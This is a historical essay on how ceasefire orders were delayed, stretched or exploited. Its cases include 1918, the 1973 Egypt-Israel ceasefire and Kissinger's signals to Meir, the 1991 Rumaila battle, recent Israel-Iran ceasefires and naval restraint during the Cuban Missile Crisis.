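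The incentives were the reverse of those in Feaver's model, in which an officer who keeps fighting after an order to halt risks punishment. On 11 November the order did not take effect until 11:00, so an officer could attack at 10:30 without risking punishment, but thought he would risk his career by holding back. Sherburne is a better witness to this fear than a serving general because he had left the army and could speak freely, although he was also angry about the attack.

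Johnson's draft report found that "needless slaughter" had occurred, and the full committee at first adopted it. The subcommittee's Democrat, Daniel Flood, objected that the draft defamed the army's leaders and that Republicans were looking for something to criticise in a war fought under a Democratic president. After three hours of argument, Johnson removed the charge on 3 March 1920. That June, according to a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers, Johnson and Bland published their own preliminary report, which again alleged "useless and criminal" waste of life. Flood insisted that the committee had already rejected it. The committee's chairman put off any action until the next session, and Congress ultimately held nobody responsible.

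### Korea and Lebanon

Delegates signed the Korean armistice at 10 in the morning on 27 July 1953, and it also took effect hours later, at 10 that night. But the agreement included a map that already showed the demarcation line, and both sides had to pull back two kilometres from it. Capturing a hill that afternoon would not have moved the line, so the agreement removed the incentive to take ground that Foch's telegram had left in place. Artillery on both sides still went on firing into the evening.

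In Lebanon in 2006 the gap lasted more than two days. The UN Security Council called for an end to the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah on 11 August, and the ceasefire began at 8 a.m. on the 14th. Israel used the time to expand its ground offensive towards the Litani River, and Hezbollah fired one of its heaviest rocket barrages of the war on the last full day. Israel was attacking ground it would have to leave, because the Council's resolution called on it to withdraw as Lebanese and UN troops moved in, whereas in 1918 the Allies attacked ground that the Germans were about to leave. Israel's political leaders had also approved the offensive, so a general who held his troops back would have been defying his government.

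## Unclear terms and an ally's signals after the October 1973 ceasefire

The ceasefire between Egypt and Israel on 22 October 1973 was "in place", so each army had to stop wherever it was. In 1918 Foch had told his troops to record exactly where they stood at 11:00, and in 1953 the negotiators in Korea had drawn their line on a map, but nobody did either in 1973. There were also no observers to see who moved afterwards. About a day later, Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army.

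The war had begun on 6 October, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on the east bank. In mid-October Israeli tanks crossed to the west bank and turned south, behind the Egyptian Third Army. By the 21st Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, feared that his forces might collapse and wanted a ceasefire, but Israel's commanders wanted a few more days of fighting.

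### From Resolution 338 to the nuclear alert

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, flew to Moscow and agreed on the text of a ceasefire resolution with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The UN Security Council passed it as Resolution 338 early on 22 October. It gave the armies twelve hours to stop, until 18:52 Cairo time. The ceasefire began about twenty minutes late, according to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), an annotated collection of declassified American documents.

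At that point the Israelis were still north of Suez City. Their artillery could hit the road from Cairo that supplied the Third Army, but they needed ground troops to close it. Fighting resumed overnight. The Israel State Archives' *23 October 1973* recounts that Israeli forces reached the outskirts of Suez City on the 23rd and blocked the Cairo road at its 101st kilometre. Estimates of how many Egyptian soldiers they trapped range from 20,000 to 40,000.

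The Council passed Resolution 339 the same day, telling both sides to return to the positions they had held when the ceasefire began and providing for UN observers. Brezhnev complained to President Nixon over the hotline, and Sadat asked both superpowers to send troops.

Just before 10 p.m. on 24 October, Washington time, the Soviet ambassador dictated to Kissinger by telephone a letter from Brezhnev proposing that American and Soviet troops go to Egypt together. If Washington refused, Brezhnev wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Nixon, overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal, did not see the letter until the next day. His advisers met into the early morning, and at 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces, including nuclear units, to DEFCON III, the highest peacetime alert. Burr thinks the letter was a bluff and that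 no Soviet leader intended to send troops. On the 25th the Council passed Resolution 340, which created a UN force to supervise the ceasefire.

### A line nobody had recorded

The armies could obey Resolution 339 only if their positions on the evening of 22 October were known. Israel had kept the exact location of its forces secret for days, and when Israeli generals briefed Kissinger a few hours before the deadline, he did not press them for it.

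The Soviets and Americans also disagreed about which moment fixed the ceasefire line. The Soviet draft of the new resolution used the moment when the Council adopted the ceasefire. The State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between Secretary of State Kissinger and the Israeli Ambassador* shows Kissinger telling the ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that he would accept only the moment when it took effect, twelve hours later. Israeli armour west of the canal had been averaging about 20 kilometres a day, so the choice could have moved the line by about ten kilometres.

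Dinitz then argued that no one could know where the line had been. Kissinger asked why, in that case, Israel cared whether the Council told it to go back. Dinitz reported this exchange in his telegrams home, which Jackson and Trachtenberg published in translation in *New Israeli Documents on the 1973 War*. Later that day Kissinger suggested that Israel give up "200-300 unimportant and insignificant yards" and plead ignorance about the rest. Dinitz answered that Israel's gains were much larger than that, and Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused even the token withdrawal. On the 24th Kissinger told Dinitz that he had instructed the American ambassador at the UN to "delay and confuse" the question of the original line.

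The missing record, though partly an oversight made in haste, helped Israel, the side that had advanced. If an Israeli and an Egyptian officer had signed a map at 18:52, Israel would have had to withdraw or openly admit a breach. Without a map, it could say both that it had honoured the ceasefire and that nobody could tell it where to withdraw to. Joseph Sisco, an American diplomat travelling with Kissinger, had suggested over lunch on 22 October that the Israelis contact the Egyptian commanders directly. The discussion was inconclusive, and the two armies did not meet for another six days.

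### What Kissinger told the Israelis

A communications breakdown in Moscow delayed Kissinger's messages to Israel about the agreement by several hours. To make up for this, he cabled Dinitz that he would understand if the Israelis "required some additional time for military dispositions". He could accept their taking "slightly longer" than the twelve hours.

Kissinger then flew to Tel Aviv and met Meir early in the afternoon of the 22nd. He told her that there would be no "violent protests from Washington if something happens during the night, while I'm flying". He added that nothing could happen in Washington until noon the next day. Meir said that Israel would not stop if the Egyptians and Syrians didn't. Kissinger replied, "Even if they do." The National Security Archive published the American record of the meeting. Its *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire*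 (2003) interprets his remarks as secret permission to break the agreement he had just made in Moscow.

A more lenient reading is that Kissinger was offering a few hours' leeway to an ally that had received late notice. The words "slightly longer" fit that reading well. He later wrote of "a sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis, and on 1 November he complained to Meir that they had not told him what they intended. He said he had had no reason to think another twelve or twenty-four hours would be decisive.

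That complaint is partly convincing. At the military briefing on the 22nd, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, told Kissinger that the army hadn't managed to finish off the Third Army and would need two or three more days. Kissinger therefore knew what the generals wanted. But Elazar's estimate also supports Kissinger's claim about timing, since it implied that the Israelis couldn't finish in one night. They actually cut off the Third Army in about a day.

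The slack was also longer than the word "slightly" suggests. Noon in Washington was 6 p.m. in Israel, so Kissinger was telling Meir to expect no serious American reaction for about 23 hours after the deadline. In the terms of Feaver's model, he had told her that the chance of punishment was close to zero until then. (Israel was not America's agent in Feaver's sense, but it depended on an American airlift for its ammunition.)

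*A Self-Inflicted Wound?* (Jackson and Trachtenberg, 2021) goes beyond the lenient reading, concluding that Kissinger "essentially reneged" on his agreement with the Soviet leadership and directly encouraged Israel to continue well after the ceasefire was due to begin. His words "Even if they do" are hard to explain in any other way, because they allow for an attack on Egyptians who had stopped shooting. The evidence that he encouraged Israel on the night of the 22nd is therefore strong, but the evidence that he wanted the whole Third Army encircled is weaker, because he never explicitly told Meir to encircle it.

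Kissinger's messages on the 23rd were mixed. At 12:40 p.m. his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned Dinitz and asked Israel to cease fire immediately. When Dinitz objected that Israeli troops had to shoot back, Scowcroft said they should at least stop advancing. But in private that afternoon, by Dinitz's account, Kissinger said he wanted Israel's position in the field to improve as much as possible, provided it did not badly damage American relations with the Soviets and the Arabs. In the evening he pointed out that 25,000 Egyptians would soon have no water or supplies, which would give Israel the upper hand anyway. Dinitz may have made Kissinger sound friendlier than he was, since he was reporting to a prime minister who felt the Americans had imposed the ceasefire on her, but his telegrams fit the American record of the day before.

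The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suspected a secret deal in Tel Aviv. Time reported that Sadat's press adviser, Ashraf Ghorbal, said Israel was "cheating on the ceasefire, and the U.S. is helping it to cheat".

### Who fired first, and who decided to continue

Israel officially denied starting the fighting after the ceasefire. In a message that Dinitz passed to Kissinger on the 23rd, Meir gave her personal assurance of this and said Egypt had already committed 17 violations. Israel also had a copy of a message in which the Egyptian war minister called on his forces to keep fighting and promised them air support.

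The claim that Egyptian troops fired first could well be true, since the Third Army had good reason to try to keep open the supply road it was about to lose. But Burr can't establish who moved first. Craig Daigle, an editor of the State Department's volume on the war, told Egypt Independent that the Egyptians may have been trying to get out, but that Israel responded aggressively and went on violating the ceasefire. Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, concluded at the time that Egypt needed a truce to reorganise, while the Israelis had "no real interest" in stopping.

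Even if Egyptian soldiers did fire first, self-defence is a poor explanation for the Israeli advance past Suez City to the port of Adabiya. The advance closed every supply route to an army that the Israeli chief of staff had said he wanted to finish. Dinitz told Scowcroft that troops in the heat of battle sometimes need to take "this hill or that hill" to save lives, and self-defence might justify gains that small. An American division later invoked self-defence for a much larger attack at Rumaila in 1991.

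The Israeli commanders pushed for the advance, and the political leadership approved it. On 20 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had told Meir that with luck the army would hold a line from Suez to Ismailia by Monday evening, according to the Israel State Archives' *20 October 1973*. The ceasefire came into force that Monday evening, before the army had reached Suez. Meir had expected another two or three days before she had to deal with a resolution.

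That evening the cabinet approved further operations if Egypt failed to observe the ceasefire. Major General Avraham Adan, whose division was leading the drive on Suez, later wrote that he had wondered whether every level of command above him would welcome an advance in response to Egyptian fire. He decided that night to complete the drive the next day.

The cabinet did not meet on the 23rd. Elazar wanted two more days to complete the encirclement and sent Haim Bar-Lev, a former chief of staff who was overseeing the southern front, to persuade Meir. Bar-Lev told her that the army was strung out in long lines that would be hard to defend, and that the Egyptians had not yet suffered a decisive blow. She gave the high command freedom to improve its positions. She also told the American ambassador that day that her troops had orders to fight on until the Egyptians stopped. At 18:03 she announced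 to parliament that Israel had accepted Resolution 338.

So Adan and Elazar did not defy their government. But the cabinet's permission depended on Egyptian conduct, and the officers who judged that conduct wanted to continue. A minister in Tel Aviv had no independent way to check whether an Egyptian battalion had attacked or had only fired at a tank moving towards it, because there were no observers at the front.

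### How the advance stopped

The nuclear alert came too late to explain Israel's halt. On the evening of 23 October in Washington, already the 24th in Israel, Dinitz passed on Meir's promise that Israel would stop shooting if Egypt ordered a ceasefire and kept to it. Fighting continued during the 24th, when Adan's division lost 80 dead in a failed attempt to take Suez City. By the end of that day the State Department had reports that the front was quiet. Brezhnev's letter and the alert both came late that evening.

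Earlier American pressure may have helped, including a warning of a "severe deterioration" in relations if Israel launched further offensives. Israel also had most of what it wanted by then. Its troops had completed the encirclement, and the fighting in Suez City had shown how heavy the losses would be if they went further.

Moscow and Washington disagreed about whether the ceasefire was holding. On 25 October Brezhnev wrote that Israeli aircraft were bombing Ismailia and that fighting was continuing in Suez, while Washington insisted there were no significant violations. Each government relied largely on what its own ally told it. There were too few UN observers to settle the matter, and Sadat complained on 26 October that Israel was preventing UN staff from reaching the area.

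Superpower pressure was probably the main reason the Third Army survived. On the 26th the army tried to break out, and Israeli ground and air forces drove it back. Senior Pentagon officials proposed that the United States supply the Egyptians itself. At about 11 that night Kissinger told Dinitz, "You will not be permitted to destroy the army," and gave Israel until 8 a.m. to let in food and other non-military supplies. Otherwise, Washington would join the rest of the Security Council against Israel on the issue.

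Meir still refused to make a proposal. Sadat ended the impasse by accepting direct talks between Egyptian and Israeli officers, on condition that Israel let through one convoy of non-military supplies under UN and Red Cross supervision. Israel agreed on the morning of 27 October. The generals met the next day at Kilometre 101 on the Cairo road, and the first convoy went in. Israel also gained from the talks, which covered its prisoners of war. Meir made further supplies depend on their release and on an end to Egypt's blockade of the Red Sea.

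Egypt and Israel never agreed where the line of 22 October had run. Kissinger spent two long evenings in early November trying to get Meir to accept the line "in principle", but she insisted it was impossible to determine. Sadat eventually accepted a formula Meir had put to Kissinger, which dealt with the question as part of a wider separation of forces. Under the disengagement agreement of January 1974 both armies moved to new lines, and the encirclement ended in February.

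### Turning back the aircraft in June 2025

On 23 June 2025 President Trump announced a ceasefire to end twelve days of war between Israel and Iran. The two sides exchanged strikes up to the deadline early the next day, much as gunners had in 1918. Trump later complained that Israel had hit Iran very hard once the deal was made. He conceded that the Israelis "were entitled to" do so, but said nobody had expected it (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on the Situation in Israel and Iran*).

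Israel then accused Iran of firing missiles after the deadline. According to Newsday (2025), an Israeli military official said defences had intercepted two missiles, while Iran's military denied firing any. Israel's defence minister promised a forceful response, and aircraft took off for Iran. Trump criticised the plan to reporters, then posted a demand that Israel not drop its bombs: "BRING YOUR PILOTS HOME, NOW!" He also phoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and by his own account told him to turn the planes back.

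Israel seems to have called off most of the planned raid, but it still carried out a strike. Trump told reporters that morning that the Israelis "didn't do anything". Netanyahu's office, quoted in Michigan Public's *After lashing out at Israel and Iran* (2025), said that the air force had struck a radar installation near Tehran and had refrained from further attacks because of the conversation with Trump. It is unclear whether the aircraft hit the radar before the call or whether Netanyahu kept one target from a longer list. The size of the recall is also unknown, as Trump said only that there had been "a lot of planes".

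Trump had no authority over Israeli pilots, who could turn back only on orders from their own commanders. But his demand was much harder to misread than Kissinger's "slightly longer", because he named a specific action in public while the aircraft were in the air. It was also easier to obey, because the pilots would give up no ground by turning back and Israel could send them again the next day, whereas Elazar thought he had one chance to trap the Third Army.

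Claims about what Trump said in private warrant caution. In 1973, too, the official American position was that Israel must stop, and the record of Kissinger's conversation with Meir became public only thirty years later.

### Whether the April 2026 ceasefire covered Lebanon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 8 April, hours after accepting a two-week ceasefire, the three gave different accounts of its terms. Pakistan, which had helped to mediate, said that the ceasefire also applied in Lebanon, where Israeli troops were fighting the Iran-backed armed group Hezbollah. Netanyahu said that it did not cover Hezbollah. That day the Israeli military said it had struck more than 100 targets across Lebanon within ten minutes, its largest wave of strikes there since 1 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week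 ceasefire*.

Delay can't explain those strikes, because an air force has to choose its targets and arm its aircraft well before it can hit 100 places in ten minutes. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, also said publicly that Israel would go on using "every operational opportunity" against Hezbollah. His forces were following their government's stated reading of the deal. The strikes were a breach by the government if Pakistan's account of the terms was right, but not if Netanyahu's was.

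The parties disagreed about whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon, which a map of the front could not have settled, as it might have in 1973. The mediators could have avoided the dispute by naming Lebanon in the text, but they might then have lost the deal, which they reached at the last moment under an American threat of massive bombing. It was just as unclear when the ceasefire began, and Iran's Farsi version of the plan accepted uranium enrichment while the English version did not mention that acceptance. Iranian drones and missiles also hit Gulf states after the announcement, which raised the separate question of who controlled Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

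Hezbollah had not said whether it would observe the ceasefire. One of its officials said it would keep firing at Israel unless Israel also agreed to stop, so the dispute over the ceasefire's scope gave both sides in Lebanon a reason to continue fighting.

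## The right of self-defence and the Battle of Rumaila in 1991

Orders to cease fire nearly always allow a unit to defend itself. Without that exception, troops would not be permitted to return fire if they were attacked by an enemy platoon that had not heard about the ceasefire or had chosen to ignore it. Few commanders would pass on an order that ruled out self-defence, and few soldiers would obey it.

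Permission to fire in self-defence is hard to limit. A soldier who may return fire may usually also shoot first at someone about to attack him, and he has to judge from a distance what that person intends. It is also unclear whether he may fire only at the man who shot or at the whole column behind him. A unit can also move forward during a ceasefire, frighten enemy troops into shooting, and then defend itself, which may be how the Israeli advance of October 1973 began.

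On 2 March 1991, two days after American forces halted in the Gulf War, an American division destroyed a retreating Iraqi column near the Rumaila oil field in southern Iraq. The division's commander, Major General Barry McCaffrey, called the attack self-defence. In the New Yorker article *Overwhelming Force*, Hersh (2000) collected evidence against him from other officers and soldiers.

### The halt of 28 February

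By the evening of 27 February, a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. At 22:30 Saudi time, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telephoned General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, to ask if there was any military reason not to stop. In *Lucky War*, Swain (1994), who was the US Third Army's historian, reconstructs that night from the army's orders and logs.

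Lieutenant General John Yeosock, the Third Army's commander, warned his two corps shortly after 23:00 to expect a ceasefire at 05:00. One of them, VII Corps, had stopped its troops by 01:30. Washington then moved the ceasefire to 08:00, which was midnight there and made the ground war 100 hours long. At 03:00 Schwarzkopf told Yeosock about the change and said he wanted as much Iraqi equipment as possible destroyed in the five hours left. The army had to restart an attack it had just stopped, and the orders had to pass through nine levels of command. Swain suggests that Schwarzkopf expected such a large force to respond faster than it could.

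The wording also caused trouble. President Bush announced a "suspension of offensive combat operations" and said it was not yet a ceasefire. The Third Army's written order used the word "ceasefire" for it four times, but Yeosock said in a later message that it was not one. Nobody had defined "offensive", so a division commander had to work out for himself whether he was allowed to advance without attacking.

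### The road junction at Safwan

The order to resume gave VII Corps one objective to seize, a road junction just north of the Iraqi town of Safwan. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, received the order by telephone and seems to have understood that he should stop traffic through the junction, not occupy it. The nearest division was heading east, and its commander was in a tank near the front, out of direct contact with the corps. His deputy later wrote that no order had mentioned seizing the junction. At 07:23 a false report of friendly fire halted the attack.

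Only helicopters had gone towards the junction. Swain believes that staff officers somewhere up the chain of command failed to distinguish a helicopter attack from a ground attack, and that Schwarzkopf's headquarters and the White House were therefore told the junction was secure.

The mistake came out during the following night, after Schwarzkopf had chosen Safwan for ceasefire talks with the Iraqi generals. He accused Yeosock and Franks of wilful disobedience and made them explain themselves in writing. The logs suggest confusion instead, since they show that each headquarters understood the order differently.

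On 1 March American troops went to take the junction and a nearby airfield, and found Iraqi troops in the way, apparently including an armoured brigade. Schwarzkopf wanted the Iraqis moved without shooting, but allowed his troops to return fire. American officers spent much of the day talking to Iraqi officers, then positioned tanks where the Iraqis could see them and threatened to attack at 16:00. The Iraqis asked for another twenty minutes, got them, and left without anyone being killed.

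### From the halt to the causeway

McCaffrey's 24th Infantry Division belonged to XVIII Airborne Corps. According to *One Hundred Hours*, a chapter of a US Army history, it had 25,000 soldiers, 241 tanks and 221 Bradley fighting vehicles, and its task was to block the Euphrates valley so that Iraqi forces in Kuwait could not escape north. Swain's figures put the division 20 to 30 kilometres west of a causeway across Lake Hammar at the halt, while Hersh's put it about 40 kilometres west. The causeway was one of five Iraqi escape routes.

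On 28 February the division moved its security zone forward about ten kilometres, apparently to reach a crashed American helicopter. Around noon on 1 March a company under Captain Richard Averna advanced again and fought small skirmishes until 21:00. At 22:07 the division told the corps that it was moving to a line short of the causeway roads, "looking for abandoned equipment". The corps commander, Lieutenant General Gary Luck, had told the division not to get into a fight.

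Luck's headquarters issued new rules of engagement that day, though Averna said they didn't reach him until early on the 2nd. Units could take any measure necessary against "enemy attack or imminent attack", but needed Luck's approval for offensive action. They were to treat an approaching Iraqi vehicle as non-hostile if its turret pointed backwards, and as hostile otherwise. In both cases they had to try to let the crew surrender before firing. They could also set up roadblocks, and were not to let enemy personnel leave the war zone.

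The turret rule dealt only with hostile intent, and the same order told units to stop Iraqis leaving, so The New Yorker overstates these rules when it says they gave Iraqi units the right to retreat freely if their guns faced backwards. But Brigadier General Steven Arnold, the Third Army's operations officer, told the magazine that his planners had given the Iraqis a safe route that included the causeway, and that they would have chosen another if they had known two American brigades were there. The Third Army was therefore sending Iraqis towards troops whom another headquarters had told to let nobody out.

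### The morning of 2 March

Averna's company set off at 05:30. About 45 minutes later, American units saw many vehicles driving north across the causeway. The battalion commander refused a request to open fire, then allowed only artillery, reportedly to make the Iraqis surrender. Before any shells landed, one of Averna's platoons ran into a small defensive position with two armoured vehicles and seven men on foot. In the account Averna gave Swain that November, the men fired rocket-propelled grenades and the vehicles moved out to fire Sagger anti-tank missiles. The Americans fired back, Iraqi tanks approached, and within ten minutes the company had destroyed 18 vehicles.

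The division reported the first grenade at 08:09, in daylight. But McCaffrey told a Senate committee in May 1991 that the first fire had come before dawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One of the Biggest Gulf Battles Came After Cease-Fire*.

A lull followed, lasting less than forty minutes judging by the division's log, though Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Lamar, McCaffrey's operations officer, swore it was about two hours. The New Yorker found no confirmed Iraqi fire during the lull. Lamar said he reminded McCaffrey of the new rules and urged him to get higher authority. McCaffrey then made a telephone call, which Lamar assumed was to Luck, but Luck said he and McCaffrey had not spoken.

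At 09:05 McCaffrey ordered his forces to target the causeway, and at 09:40 he sent in a company of Apache attack helicopters. The division's aviation chief, Colonel Burt Tackaberry, had already flown low over the column without drawing fire. He told The New Yorker that he was ordered to let no more vehicles escape, so he fired a few rounds over them and then hit the lead vehicle, an ammunition truck, which blocked the road. Two infantry battalions held the western side while tanks swept up from the south. In mid-morning, Apache crews reported that the Iraqis weren't shooting back and were jumping into ditches.

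The Third Army counted 225 vehicles and weapons that afternoon, including 81 tanks, 95 armoured personnel carriers and 23 trucks. McCaffrey told the Senate that his troops had destroyed at least 630, and Hersh puts the number at about 700. Most of the difference is in the trucks. McCaffrey later listed 187 tanks and other armoured vehicles, which is close to the Third Army's count, but at least 400 trucks. Nobody made an accurate count of the Iraqi dead. A rocket hit a bus carrying civilians and children.

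Swain records one American wounded, and one tank lost when an Iraqi tank exploded beside it. According to the Los Angeles Times, McCaffrey said that one American had died and that the division had also lost a Bradley.

### What the army investigated

In the summer of 1991 an anonymous letter, apparently from an officer in one of the division's command posts, accused McCaffrey of a war crime. The army's Criminal Investigation Division took testimony from 180 witnesses and filled 18 volumes. In 1994, in reply to a former soldier's complaint, the army said the evidence showed that the Iraqis had started the fighting. It had concluded that the division's response was appropriate and within the rules of engagement.

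One of the division's brigades had earlier looked into two allegations that American soldiers had fired on prisoners or surrendering Iraqis in the days before the battle. It found neither substantiated. Hersh reports that the criminal investigators accepted those findings, though in at least one case the brigade had investigated its own men.

The investigators interviewed McCaffrey for two hours and asked him eight questions, none about Lamar's testimony that the division had ignored the ceasefire line. Colonel Ernest Dinkel, who led the inquiry, told The New Yorker that the case was closed once his team had confirmed that the Iraqis had fired. His deputy, Willie Rowell, thought the Iraqis had fired two rounds at most. Rowell doubted that he had heard the whole story, but said the team had found nothing that would have won a trial. General Gordon Sullivan, the army's vice-chief of staff,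 chose not to ask the inspector general to examine whether the response was proportionate. The inquiry is therefore reasonable evidence about the first shots but much weaker evidence about what came before and after them.

### Whether the first shots were real

Lamar told The New Yorker that there had been no incoming fire and called the battle "a giant hoax". In 1991, however, he had testified both that the Iraqis had done nothing to provoke the attack and that McCaffrey was protecting troops who "had been fired on". Several soldiers near the front saw only an orderly retreat.

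Averna, however, gave a detailed account of Iraqi fire. Colonel Ronald Townsend, the division's artillery commander, also thought the Iraqis had fired at least one anti-tank round, and he had no reason to help McCaffrey, with whom he had quarrelled. Colonel John Le Moyne, the brigade commander, guessed that an Iraqi at a guard post had woken up, seen American vehicles and fired in panic. That would fit most of the testimony, because the column could have been driving home peacefully while someone at a post near the road shot at Averna's platoon.

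The most likely explanation is that a few real shots were fired, but a planned Iraqi attack is very unlikely. McCaffrey himself told the investigators that it seemed "sort of screwy" to take on an armoured unit with grenades.

### Whether the response was proportionate

McCaffrey wrote to Hersh that he had faced "unknown and largely unknowable enemy forces and intentions". He argued that people would rightly have condemned him if he had waited and lost men. He told the investigators that he had seen three possible threats: Iraqis who had already crossed the causeway, others firing from the oil field, and perhaps another force coming from Basra. Yeosock had made the safety of the force his first priority, and the brigade's orders that morning were to answer fire with "overwhelming violence". Powell and Schwarzkopf both defended the attack. McCaffrey told the Senate that his troops had deliberately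 spared many vehicles farther away.

Other generals thought McCaffrey had gone much too far. Ronald Griffith, who commanded the 1st Armored Division, said many of the Iraqi tanks were on transporters with their guns facing backwards, "just a bunch of tanks in a train". Yeosock told Hersh that McCaffrey had been "looking for a battle". Some of the critics had old grievances against him, including disputes over fuel, but tanks on transporters would have posed little threat regardless.

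Swain takes a middle position, considering the company's first fight justified and the later attack "somewhat disproportional". He stresses that McCaffrey could only guess what the main Iraqi force intended. That uncertainty is a fair defence of firing on the position that had shot at McCaffrey's men and of keeping helicopters over the column, but it doesn't explain why he blocked the causeway. Iraqis who kept driving north would soon have been on the far side of a lake, whereas blocking the road kept hundreds of vehicles close to his troops. The corps' instruction to let nobody leave could explain the decision, but enforcing it wasn't self-defence, and an attack for that purpose needed Luck's approval.

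### Whether the advance made a clash likely

Captain Michael Bell, who had been McCaffrey's aide, came to believe that the general had moved forward to provoke the Iraqis. If an army advances in the dark after a ceasefire, he told The New Yorker, "of course somebody's going to shoot at you". His point about the risk of drawing fire is easier to accept than his claim about McCaffrey's motive. The brigade's orders for 2 March were not to draw fire, and Lamar told Swain that the division thought it was clearing ground its scouts had reached before the halt. But whatever McCaffrey intended, he had sent armoured units towards a road full of armed men who were trying to get home. Swain points out that the Iraqis who fired at Averna's vehicles could also say that they were defending themselves.

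It is unclear how much McCaffrey's superiors knew. Yeosock and the corps operations officer said they had not known about the move, and Griffith told The New Yorker that the distances in the division's logs were wrong by dozens of miles. McCaffrey denied ever reporting a false position. The report at 22:07 on 1 March partly supports him, because the corps heard that the division was advancing. But a report of a search for abandoned equipment, short of the causeway, would not have warned anyone that a battle was likely.

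The two armies had not agreed on a line between them that morning. Yeosock had spent the night drawing one on a wall map at his headquarters, but it could not take effect until the generals met at Safwan on 3 March.

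## Orders for restraint during the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, after American reconnaissance found Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, American and Soviet forces were on high alert, but both governments wanted to avoid fighting each other. On the evening of 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, which he called a quarantine, while the Pentagon prepared to bomb and invade. Until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, Kennedy needed the crews of ships, aircraft and missiles to stay ready for war without starting one.

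An order for restraint covers only what its author has thought of. A large force carries out patrols, test launches and training flights approved weeks earlier, which go ahead unless someone cancels them. To cancel one, an official has to know that it exists, see how it might look to the other side, and have authority over it. In a crisis, the people with enough authority are also the busiest. An alert makes it harder to catch these activities because it sets off prepared plans across the whole force at once.

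Kennedy worried that American crews in Turkey and Italy might fire their Jupiter nuclear missiles if the Soviets attacked them, so he had the Joint Chiefs order the European command not to release the warheads even then. The command had acknowledged the order by 23 October, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a collection of declassified notes and journals.

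### The quarantine and the submarines

On 23 October Kennedy feared a "real fight" if a Soviet ship refused inspection, and he had the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, review the navy's instructions. That evening McNamara went to Flag Plot, the navy's operations room in the Pentagon, and argued with Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, over whether the navy should follow its customary procedures, which meant trying to board ships that didn't cooperate, or even attacking them. Most accounts date the argument to the 24th, but the journalist Michael Dobbs found evidence for the 23rd. *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) traces some of the trouble between the two men to events in the intelligence room next door.

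Anderson had not disobeyed anyone. He wanted to run the blockade in the usual way, which Huntington's bargain left to him. By the next evening, though, McNamara had changed the procedure so that a ship that made contact with a Soviet vessel had to call Anderson before boarding, and Anderson had to call McNamara. Anderson found such interventions maddening, but other navy leaders thought them a reasonable use of civilian control.

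The arrangement worked. Captains had to ask before boarding a ship, so Washington knew about each boarding before it happened. On October 25 the destroyer *Gearing* intercepted a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, and followed it without boarding. On October 26 the navy boarded a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, which McNamara had chosen because it was not a Soviet-bloc ship. At 7:00 the next morning he told the navy to avoid contact with another Soviet ship, the *Grozny*.

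Kennedy had less control over the hunt for Soviet submarines. On 23 October he telephoned the Pentagon to forbid depth-charge attacks meant to force a submarine to the surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed practice depth charges, which make a loud noise but are unlikely to do damage. The navy sent the fleet the procedure for signalling with these charges, and the State Department arranged to deliver it to Moscow. According to a National Security Archive chronology, the Soviet submarines received the procedure from their headquarters on 25 October.

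Four Soviet submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo, but the American crews trying to force them to the surface didn't know that (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). At 16:59 local time on 27 October, the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice charges near submarine B-59, and half an hour later the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. The submariners at first thought they were under attack. B-59 surfaced at 20:50 with its batteries running low. Kennedy and McNamara had approved the method days earlier, but the Joint Chiefs did not know that day that the navy was using grenades on a submarine (Blanton, 2022, *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*).

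What happened aboard B-59 is less certain. In the familiar version, which Michael Krepon repeats in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers voted on whether to fire the nuclear torpedo while the charges were forcing the submarine up. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, voted no. But in his own 1997 account, which History News Network quotes, Arkhipov emphasized what happened after the submarine surfaced, describing aircraft 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire.

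The Archive's chronology, which relies mainly on the destroyers' deck logs for this part, describes a calmer encounter. In it, American aircraft lit up and photographed the submarine, but nobody fired. A jazz band was playing on one destroyer, and the submarine's captain, Savitsky, realised that there was no war. The two accounts may be compatible, since a destroyer's log may not record everything an aircraft did. The National Security Archive (2022) considers that Arkhipov's account "implicitly confirms" reports of an extraordinary situation aboard, and that he helped Savitsky avoid a nuclear launch. An implicit confirmation 35 years later is reasonable evidence that the submarine came close to firing, but weak evidence that there was a formal vote.

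The hunt continued after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, because the quarantine was still in force. Early on 31 October, after 35 hours of tracking, the destroyer *Cecil* brought up another of the four submarines, B-36, while helicopters dropped practice charges. The Atlantic Fleet's commander congratulated the *Cecil*. The same kind of signal charge had frightened another submarine's crew, but B-36's captain later wrote that he had seen no aggressive actions and had come up to charge his batteries.

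### Flights and launches that nobody cancelled

The White House paid close attention to U-2 spy planes over Cuba, but no one paid the same attention to those in Alaska. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had barred flights directly over Cuba from 10 September because they feared an incident, and lifting the ban required a White House meeting.

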